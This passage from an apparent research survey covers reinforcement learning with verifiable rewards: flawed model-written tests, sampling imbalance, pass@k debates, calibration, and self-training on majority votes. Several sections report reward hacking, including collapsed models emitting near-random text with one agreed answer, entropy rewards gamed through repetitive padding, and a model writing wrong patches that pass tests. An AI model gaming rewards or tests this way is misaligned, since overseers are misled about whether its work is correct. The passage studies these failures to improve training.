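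Even when the model wrote the tests in a fresh session, they missed three quarters of the faults. This is partly because the faults were chosen to be hard, and a model that misreads a task once may misread it again. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it did not compare tests by the model that wrote the program with tests by a different model.

### How often model-written tests give the wrong verdict

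Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would reject the wrong patches from the audit. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, which is the developers' own fix. The causes included wrong import paths and expected results that contradicted the documentation.

Another model's judgment of whether the tests worked was too unreliable to replace running them. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge model made 61 checkable claims that a test would reject a particular wrong patch, and 31 were true. In the version that did not first run the tests on the reference patch, the judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed one.

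Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with newer models in *SWEPatchTest*. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 software tasks, and about a third of the patches passed the official tests. Coding agents then wrote their own tests from each task's issue. The table shows average results for four of the agents and the lowest value of $J$ consistent with those results. Runs without a clear verdict count as failures in both columns, so the actual $J$ may be higher.

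| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | $J$ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches but also half of the correct ones, so under GRPO they would push the model being trained away from many working fixes. Lu and colleagues still rank GPT-5.6 Sol first because they count the tasks on which a test suite fails on the original code, passes on the reference patch and classifies every patch correctly. Its suites met this standard on 9.2% of tasks. The standard is very strict, since misclassifying one of about 133 patches is enough to fail it.

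The official tests, which set the standard of correctness here, have errors too. In one task, they required a list of network addresses in a particular order, while GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order but required an error for an empty setting. The issue mentioned neither requirement, so some of the "errors" in the table are disagreements about details the task left open.

### Contest tests with outputs from correct programs

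Model-written tests do better when existing correct programs supply the expected outputs, because the model then only has to find useful inputs. Programming contests suit this approach because many correct human solutions are available. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) compared five such suites on 7,538 contest problems with 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. In one of the suites, TACO, a language model writes the inputs directly. The last two columns are calculated from the measured rates, and the final one assumes that 10% of a model's programs are correct.

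| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | $J$ | Wrong share of the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 0.46 | 56% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.60 | 53% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 0.62 | 59% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 0.62 | 59% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 0.82 | 28% |

Each suite has a clearly positive $J$, but a model at this success rate would train on more wrong programs than correct ones with every suite except AutoCode. AutoCode's developers made the comparison, so an independent test might give it a smaller lead. They also reported results for model-written programs on a second set of 720 recent problems, where AutoCode accepted 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones. They could not run the other methods on that set.

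*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports that its generated tests accepted 91.4% of correct programs and rejected 87.8% of wrong ones. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025) classified every collected solution correctly, but a new model may make mistakes that none of those solutions contain.

HardTests (He et al.) shows how much a test suite's performance depends on whether people or language models wrote the programs it checks. The paper compares its own tests with TACO's on both kinds of program, using the contest sites' verdicts or official tests as the correct answers. The table gives the share of accepted programs that were wrong, on the easiest and hardest of four groups of problems.

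| Author of the programs | TACO, easiest | TACO, hardest | HardTests, easiest | HardTests, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 82% | 5% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 37% | 1% | 18% |
| People | 4% | 38% | 7% | 36% |

HardTests was much better than TACO at judging model-written programs for hard problems, but the two were nearly equal on human-written programs. He et al. attribute this to slow programs. Among the wrong programs, 30% of the model-written ones and 15% of the human-written ones ran out of time, and HardTests includes many large inputs that expose slow programs. This may be why HardTests looks no better than TACO in AutoCode's comparison, which used human submissions. However, HardTests accepted 93% of correct human programs in its own evaluation and 74% in AutoCode's, so small differences between suites from different papers are weak evidence that one is better.

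### Ways to reduce the errors, and their costs

The kind of test matters more than the number, although adding tests is the most direct way to catch more errors. Liu and colleagues cut their HumanEval suite from 764 tests per task to 16 and still caught nearly as many wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small suite and 76.2% on the large one. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has a quarter as many tests as CodeContests, but over 80% more of its problems have tests that judge both correct and incorrect submissions with at least 90% accuracy.

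For HardTests, most of the benefit came from having the model write programs that generate inputs. On the hardest problems for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 92% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong when the model wrote every input directly. Adding inputs from generator programs reduced this to 52%, and then adding inputs aimed at likely mistakes reduced it to 44%. Creating the tests cost about $0.23 per problem in model fees. Measuring a suite's accuracy can take far more computation than writing it. Wang and colleagues needed over 300 million program runs on 25,000 processor cores to evaluate CodeContests and CodeContests+.

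Running each new test on a reference solution removes the tests that the reference fails, which would have been most of the tests in Rajan's experiment. But this requires a correct reference, and only 68% of the contest problems that He and colleagues collected came with a correct program. To guard against faulty references, they ran up to eight programs per problem and required two to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

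A reference can also make tests too narrow, because it contains choices that the task left open. TestJack addresses this by writing tests from the task description and using the reference only to confirm the expected results. The second agent must still judge what the task requires.

A test that accepts every program will pass on the reference, so a useful test must also fail on some wrong program. In the versions of Rajan's experiment that ran each test on the reference first, the judge endorsed 42 tests that could be checked by running them, and 16 of those still accepted the wrong patch they were meant to reject.

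*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) built tests from known errors. Two kinds of language model looked for false positives, which are wrong patches that had passed the existing tests, without seeing those tests or the reference patch. The researchers turned the inputs that exposed an error into new tests. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference patch and every patch the models had not labelled a false positive, which left 493 tests across 143 tasks.

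Auditing every passing patch this way is expensive, but patches for the same task often share mistakes. On three benchmarks, a cheaper version of TestJack audited a random selection of patches and reused the resulting tests on the others. It found 72.4% of the errors that the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost.

Separating the person or model that writes the tests from the one that writes the code can also help. Even using a fresh session with the same model raised detection from 14% to 25% in Konstantinou's experiment. *Automating Autograding* (2024) compared instructors' tests with a language model's tests on students' programs for 26 beginner exercises. The instructors' tests accepted all valid programs but missed 14.6% of the invalid ones. The model's tests missed 0.2% of the invalid programs but wrongly rejected 7.2% of the valid ones, all in three exercises. The two kinds of test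 could therefore complement each other, although the study used their combined verdicts to decide which programs were valid, so neither was measured against a fully independent standard.

Human repair is slower and still leaves some tests that accept wrong code. According to Rajan, engineers working on SWE-bench Pro V2 spent a total of 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 later tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 100 tasks from the repaired set, and it succeeded on 23.

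Developers can also remove doubtful tasks instead of repairing them. The Qwen Team built an agent that reads the task, the project and the tests, and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. In the best setup, its judgements of whether the tests match the instructions had an F1 score of 0.81 against human labels. Flawed tasks were much more common among those an earlier Qwen model had never solved than among those it often solved. A success rate of zero can therefore mean that the tests reject correct work rather than that the problem is too hard for the model.

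## Which problems a correctness filter leaves out

Even a perfect filter drops the problems the model never solves. Most training loops also sample the same number of solutions for every problem, so solutions to problems the model already solves well make up most of the training set.

### Equal sampling gives unequal training data

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to each problem and a perfect check accepts only the correct ones. A problem that the model solves 50% of the time gets four accepted solutions on average, and one that it solves 1% of the time gets 0.08. With 100 problems of each kind, the training set would contain about 400 solutions to the easier problems and 8 to the harder ones. About 92 of the harder problems would have no accepted solutions and so would be missing from the training set.

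GRPO also skips problems, but it skips very easy ones as well as very hard ones, because equal rewards within a group make every advantage zero. For a problem with success rate $p$ and groups of $G$ samples, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | Average number accepted out of eight | Chance that none is accepted | Chance that GRPO makes no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.92 | 0% | 92% |
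| 90% | 7.2 | 0% | 43% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 43% | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 99% | 99% |

GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, which narrows the gap between problems somewhat. Measured by the total advantage of its correct answers, the 50% problem contributes about 18 times as much as the 1% problem on average, compared with 50 times under rejection sampling.

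### Hard problems missing from real training sets

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. That part consists of solutions GPT-3.5 wrote to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and keeps only those with the correct final answer. It contained no accepted solution for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level. That level had more problems than any other in the original set, but only 10.5% of the accepted solutions.

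More sampling could probably have recovered many of the missing problems. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small mathematics model, solved 90% of the MATH-500 test problems at least once given over 100 attempts at each, and with enough attempts DeepSeekMath models solved more than 99%. These figures come from other models and other problems, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 could have solved the ones it missed. They are also based only on final answers, some of which may be correct by luck.

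Repeating the loop can make the imbalance worse, an effect known as tail narrowing. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, trained four open models for several rounds on their own correct solutions. With one or two samples per problem, three of the models performed worse than they had after training on the original reference solutions. With more samples, most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. Compared with the original data, the self-generated solutions covered easier problems, were shorter and used more predictable wording.

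Adding a reference solution for every problem the model had failed to solve improved results at all sampling levels. This suggests the missing problems cause part of the plateau. But the reference solutions also contain reasoning the model could not produce, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of covering more problems from the benefit of new information.

In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested which problems help most in training. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and sorted the problems into easy ones (solved more than 87.5% of the time), hard ones (less than 12.5%) and boundary problems in between. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

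Training on only the easy or only the hard problems gave much worse results than training on all of them. Training on only the boundary problems did better than the full set, but by just 0.2 percentage points. Spending the whole sampling budget on boundary problems worked best. This is partly because DPO needs both a correct and an incorrect answer from the model to the same problem, and boundary problems supply the most such pairs.

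### Does RLVR extend what a model can solve?

If training mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds, it may make the model more reliable without helping it solve anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. For a single problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and the second never. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

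In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem. The base models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In a training run the researchers did themselves, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

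Lucky answers do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the school-level problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas learning from a stronger teacher can expand the range of problems it can solve.

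Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a fall in the average can hide real gains. They followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Most of this loss came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

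However, 256 failures do not prove that a model could not solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. A newly solved problem may therefore be one the model could already solve, but only very rarely, and no finite number of failed samples can fully rule this out.

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. The 2025 paper on ProRL, a model given prolonged RLVR training on varied tasks, argued that such training does extend what a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested ProRL and three other models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem and up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt. The last column is calculated from the reported results.

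| Trained model | Lead over base at $k=1$ (points) | Lead at $k=128$ (points) | Problems only the base model solved | Problems only the trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The base model's eventual lead over the two smaller models is statistically significant, while neither larger model shows a significant loss. Prolonged training therefore did not prevent the reversal in ProRL, at least in mathematics. But every trained model also solved some problems that its base model never did, so the results partly support both sides of the dispute. Some problems appear in the last two columns by chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts may well fail all of another 128.

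Yang also re-examined four of the models behind the original claim. All four fell behind their base models at some $k$ between 25 and 74, but for three of them the loss could be due to chance. The fourth model's loss was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. These results are weak evidence against a loss, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a difference of one or two points. A tight token limit can also hide the base models' advantage, because they tend to write longer answers and get cut off more often. For DeepScaleR, the same 1,000 problems showed no reversal with a limit of 8,000 tokens but a significant one with 32,000.

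#### Where the losses come from

The losses are concentrated in a few problems. Among the hardest problems that the base model could solve, solve rates rose several-fold on some and fell to zero on others. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. Every reversal disappeared when the 2–3% of problems that only the base model had solved were removed.

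On these problems, the trained models gave one particular wrong answer in 51–58% of attempts in the 32,000-token tests, and in half the cases this was already the base model's most common wrong answer. They did not run out of room or format their answers badly. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time. This repetition of wrong answers resembles the confirmation bias of self-training without an outside check, although these models had trained against answer keys. Because these were test problems, training on other problems must have strengthened the wrong answer.

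*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a possible explanation by modeling training as a shift in probability between solution strategies that many problems share. In this model, when each strategy suits only some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model. If the hardest problems are among those that become harder, the base model overtakes the trained model on pass@$k$ at large $k$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the trained model's disadvantage to problems that the base model solves only rarely.

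Yang controlled for other differences between public models by training one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with four versions of GRPO and, separately, on reference solutions to 1,405 problems. With up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around $k=200$. At $k=4{,}096$ they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did, a gap that could be chance for any one of them. The model trained on reference solutions solved 24 more than the base model, although its gain at $k=1$ was only about half that of the GRPO models. This supports Yue's contrast between reinforcing a model's own solutions and adding solutions from outside.

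Results for agents, models that use tools over several steps, look more favourable to RLVR. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent solved 81% of one category of tasks with 64 attempts, compared with 77% for the base agent, although it did slightly worse with one attempt. The search agent in *KARL* (2026) scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. The base model might still overtake it with more attempts, since the trained mathematics models often fell behind only after tens or hundreds.

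*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the dispute as still open. In the mathematics tests above, RLVR makes some problems solvable and others no longer solvable, and the net change at large $k$ is much smaller than the gain on the first attempt.

### More samples, hints and adaptive curricula

The most direct remedy is to sample hard problems more often. Tong and colleagues tried two versions, both with a cap on the number of attempts. One collected 40 correct solutions to every problem, and the other collected more for harder problems, up to 192 each. Models trained on either set did better than models trained on a set of the same size built by sampling every problem equally often. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, use a schedule that takes less compute. They make two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved and 100 more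 at any that remain. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time then has about a two-in-three chance of entering the training set, compared with 8% for eight attempts.

Rebalancing also increases the influence of the filter's errors on hard problems. Suppose a model produces sound solutions to an easy problem 50% of the time and to a hard one 0.5% of the time, and 1% of its unsound solutions reach the right answer by luck. If the filter checks only final answers, about 1% of the solutions it accepts for the easy problem will be unsound, compared with about two-thirds for the hard one.

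| Sampling method | Flawed share, easy problem | Flawed share, hard problem | Flawed share of all accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts at each problem | 1% | 67% | 3% |
| 40 accepted solutions to each problem | 1% | 67% | 34% |

The check is equally accurate in both rows. Under equal sampling, the hard problem contributes so few solutions that flaws in them hardly matter, but under the second method it supplies half of the training set. Rao's estimates for repeated sampling suggest the same pattern. Oversampling is therefore safest when the model rarely reaches an accepted answer by luck, or when a further check examines the reasoning.

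Hints let a model solve hard problems with less computation. Besides showing the model the answer, as STaR does, Ding and colleagues tried showing it a full reference solution, the first steps of one, or a stronger model's comments on a failed attempt. Showing a full solution weakens the answer check at least as much as showing the answer alone. Partial solutions are a better compromise because the model must still complete the remaining steps, but they require worked solutions. Comments from a stronger model can add knowledge the first model lacks, but they can also add the stronger model's mistakes.

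Adaptive curricula choose problems according to the model's current ability. They can also help with problems that are too hard to give any signal at first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies such problems as the reason standard RLVR struggles to extend what a model can solve. HS-STaR makes three attempts at each problem, then uses the remaining sampling budget on those that seem to be at the boundary of the model's ability. It beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on three models.

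Three attempts give only a rough estimate, though. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail all three attempts about half the time. HS-STaR therefore drops an unsolved problem only if a process reward model also gives the attempts low scores, so the reward model's errors affect which problems stay in training.

Chen and colleagues give the most weight to problems with no correct answer in eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO can't learn from these problems, so Chen and colleagues use fixed rewards of +1 and −1, which push the model away from the wrong answers it sampled. On OlympiadBench, their model matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5% and raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%. GRPO reached a higher pass@1, 39.6%, but fell below the base model at large $k$. Stopping training early also preserved much of the pass@256, but it too gave a lower pass@1 than full GRPO training.

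A curriculum that favours unsolved problems will also favour broken ones, as the Qwen Team's findings on coding tasks suggest. If an answer key is wrong, GRPO does not train the model on the problem as long as every sample fails the check, but a method with fixed negative rewards keeps training the model away from the correct answer. Developers would need to check the answer keys of persistently unsolved problems before giving those problems more weight.

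### Calibration when training uses only successes

Rejection sampling discards wrong answers as well as unsolved problems, so the model never learns to recognize its own mistakes. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of many answers, about 80% of them are correct.

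In one study, researchers used STaR to train six models for three rounds on their own correct solutions to MATH problems. They then asked each model whether its answers were correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero means perfect calibration.

The proposed remedy, EpiCaR, uses the check's results for wrong answers as well as correct ones. The model trains on its correct solutions, as in STaR, and also learns to answer "yes" when asked whether a correct solution is right and "no" when asked about a wrong one.

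| Model | Calibration error before training | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

These results only partly support the claim that calibration gets substantially worse. STaR made calibration much worse in one model, Qwen-3-4B, and changed it little in the others. But on GSM8K, that model's calibration error fell from 0.364 to 0.099 after STaR. STaR changed the Llama models' accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so those runs provide little evidence about what happens when self-training has a large effect.

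Compared with STaR, EpiCaR reduced calibration error in the four larger models but increased it in the two smallest. With EpiCaR, all six models were better than their STaR versions at giving correct MATH answers more confidence than wrong ones.

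## Training runs that compare true answers with the model's own votes

The theory of majority voting predicts that a model trained on its own votes becomes more confident in the answers it initially gave most often, whether they are right or wrong. Researchers can test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with rewards from an answer key and the other with rewards from its own votes. In the largest runs of this kind, the copy trained on votes does about as well as the other at first, but then its accuracy collapses.

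### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran an early version of this comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 samples per vote. They used three training sets and tested each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems. With two of the training sets, 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems, voting reached about the same peak accuracy as true answers, roughly double that of the untrained model. With the third, DAPO's 17,398 problems, voting matched true answers at first. Its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the performance that true answers eventually gave, then fell while the true-answer run kept improving slowly.

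The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns the full reward because every sample agrees. The vote reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped just as accuracy fell. Training for more than two passes over the MATH problems also ended in collapse, so the good result on that set depended on stopping in time. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled problems to choose when to stop, which reintroduces a limited external check.

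He and colleagues examined the collapse more closely with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, and the same DAPO problems. Early on, training with votes matched or slightly beat training with true answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of samples that received the correct reward both fell.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of samples per vote and the size of each update batch. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per vote and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the answer the model gives most often more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer more consistently. Batch size had an even larger effect. When the model made many small updates from one batch of samples, the later updates relied on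 votes from an outdated version of the model, and in the most extreme setting training collapsed within 20 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

How long a model can train on its own votes before collapsing may indicate how much it would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later generally gained more. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, this test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the true-answer runs. However, three models collapsed at 14 to 22 steps and the other four at 112 to 195, so the evidence that the test separates strong candidates from weak ones is stronger than the evidence that it can rank similar models.

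Before collapse, the difference between the rewards can be small. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH with several rewards and reported these scores.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% | 27.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 54.2% | 17.2% | 87.3% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% | 89.8% |
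| Self-certainty | 80.2% | 50.8% | 15.7% | 80.7% |
| Low entropy | 80.2% | 49.5% | 15.6% | 87.2% |
| Votes on a paraphrased question | 81.2% | 51.2% | 15.1% | 93.7% |
| Votes by a slowly updated copy | 80.8% | 53.5% | 14.5% | 92.4% |

Training on true answers gave the best result on all three competition sets, but plain voting was only 1 to 5 points behind and did better on GSM8K. The last two rows are the paper's own methods for preventing collapse. The first labels each question with the model's votes on a paraphrase, and labels the paraphrase with its votes on the original. The second takes the votes from a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the one being trained. Both make it harder for the model to raise its reward by voting consistently for an arbitrary answer, and Zhang and colleagues report stable training with them. Neither can correct a mistake that the model makes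 on both versions of a question, or one that it made from the start.

### How confidence and entropy rewards fail

Internal rewards fail in different ways. He et al. compared five, tuning the settings separately for each. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made the model write very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so the model could improve its average by padding its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

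The paper suggests that averaging would also reduce the preference for short answers, but experiments with code cast doubt on this. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and compared test-based rewards with four confidence rewards, each averaged over tokens. With the confidence rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, while with tests it was still about 5,300. The shortened responses were also more repetitive and had fewer of the words that usually accompany step-by-step reasoning.

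Rewarding confidence still helped briefly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the model trained for low token entropy reached 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for test-based training at step 100. But all four confidence rewards then levelled off or got worse. Self-certainty, one of the most stable rewards in mathematics, did worst and fell to 9.3% by step 200. When the models could write up to 16,000 tokens, test-based training scored 17.9% at step 80, while the two best confidence rewards scored 14.0% and 14.7%.

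Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding confidence first and switching to test-based rewards partway through. This gave no significant improvement over using tests from the start. They did not train with majority votes, which are harder to define for code because two correct programs can look quite different.

### Small training sets

Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. He et al. trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps per run. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with three random seeds gave the same result each time.

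With 32 problems, the model soon agreed with itself on nearly all of them, but its answers to other problems did not get worse. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after 600 steps, about half that of the 512-problem run. The paper attributes this to the model overfitting to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. This is compatible with Ding's model, in which a larger training set gives a shared preference for one answer more time to grow.

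Test-time training often uses few problems, which may explain why it succeeds more often. When the model trained on votes for the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off.

A further experiment used 32 problems on which the vote was almost always wrong. The researchers chose them by taking 64 samples per problem and keeping problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. During training, one or two votes were correct at a few early steps, and none were after step 100. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It cannot have learned the correct answers to the 32 problems from wrong labels, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as better formatting or more consistent use of methods it already knew.

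### What happens to individual problems

To see whether internal rewards correct mistakes, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. The reward was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, not a vote. After 100 passes, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer or in one that was equally right or wrong.

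Training on one problem can also affect others. In a follow-up experiment, the model was trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. In each case, the same two problems outside the training data changed from wrong to right. Both had also improved in the first experiment, so they were already known to be easy to correct and are weak evidence of what would happen with a typical problem.

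Sharpening alone would raise single-sample accuracy only to about the level of the untrained model's majority vote, but two models trained on votes did much better. With 1,024 samples per vote, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 48.9% against 37.3% for the untrained model's vote, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 68.1% against 50.8%. The paper gives the test set as AIME 2024, though 48.9% matches the smaller model's AMC score in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which lists 15.8% for AIME. On either set, the models must have come to favour correct answers on some problems where they had favoured wrong ones. This is possible because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can change its answers to others.

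Majority-vote training can make a model worse at problems it could already solve. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of correct samples for each problem during this training. They called a problem degraded if its share started at 50% or higher and later fell by more than 20 points, unless it fell from at least 70% to no lower than 60%. They called a problem learned if its share rose from under 15% to at least 50%. Across three models and two test sets, 21.6% of problems were degraded and 0.7% were learned.

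This ratio of 31 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance. A problem that goes from 30% to 100% correct counts as neither learned nor degraded, while one that falls from 100% to 55% counts as degraded even though most of its samples are still correct. The rates also varied widely by model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The runs used a low temperature and very small update batches, and He and colleagues found that both hasten collapse. None of the runs trained on true answers, so they don't show how many problems would have degraded with a perfect check.

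Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides this damage, since the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. But the share of correct samples fell by an average of 63 points on the degraded problems. Given the sizes of the other groups, that drop implies a final accuracy of at most about 45%, so the 52.1% may come from an earlier point in training.

On many degraded problems, the correct answer still won some votes early in training, before a wrong answer took over for good. The flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next, peaked during this period and fell before test accuracy did. Developers can measure it without an answer key, but it also falls when the model settles on correct answers. One method gives less weight to unstable votes, slightly rewards common minority answers and often skips problems that have settled after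 a contest. It cut the Llama model's degraded share from 53.8% to 24.0%, with a reported accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 52.1% for plain voting.

### When the model judges its own solutions

A model can judge whether a proposed solution is correct by reading it, instead of counting votes. This should work best when checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some search, but checking that 3 × 7 + 5 = 26 takes two operations.

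He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 such puzzles, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. Both did much better than with an entropy reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own errors as a judge, then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-trained version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the version without instruction training worked with only one. They class this reward as external because it relies on easy arithmetic, but it is an internal signal because the verdict comes from the model being trained.

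*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model must work out who is which from what they say. It wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution was accepted if the share of favourable verdicts reached a threshold such as 60%, rejected if the share of unfavourable verdicts did, and otherwise dropped. The model then trained by DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions.

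In a second version, the model used its own feedback to revise solutions it had rejected, then trained on pairs of a rejected original and a revision it accepted. All models trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the table shows accuracy on puzzles with two to eight. For the Gemma models, the "own verdicts" column gives the best result from four thresholds.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True answers |
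|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
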